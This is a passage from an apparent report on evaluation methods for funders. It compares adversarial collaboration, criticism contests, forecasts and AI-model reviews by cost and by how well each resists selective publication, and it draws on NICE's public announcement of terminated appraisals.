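| Adversarial collaboration | High: roughly 1,200 hours for 22 people | Good for facts both sides agree to check, poor for distant risks | Good if neither side can block publication |
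| Criticism contest | Moderate: $119,500 in prizes, plus staff time | Moderate: the sponsor decides what to change | Poor: critics see only published models |
| Forecasts before the result | Low with AI, higher with people | Poor for the chance without a donation and the choice of outcome | Good if every forecast is public from the start |
| AI models | Low: about 75 minutes of staff time per review | Largely untested | Poor unless someone records every run |

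The compulsory part of NICE's system is the hardest to copy, and it does a lot to prevent selective publication. About a fifth of NICE's work programme is terminated appraisals, which typically end because a company sends no evidence or withdraws it. NICE announces these terminations, so outsiders can see when evidence is missing. A large AI safety funder could do something similar by listing every grant above a certain size, with the estimate made beforehand or a note that none exists.

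A funder can reserve the expensive procedures for a few proposals. At GiveWell's rate, staff could review AI criticisms of all 18 proposals in about 23 hours, then pay human opponents to examine those where an objection might change the decision.
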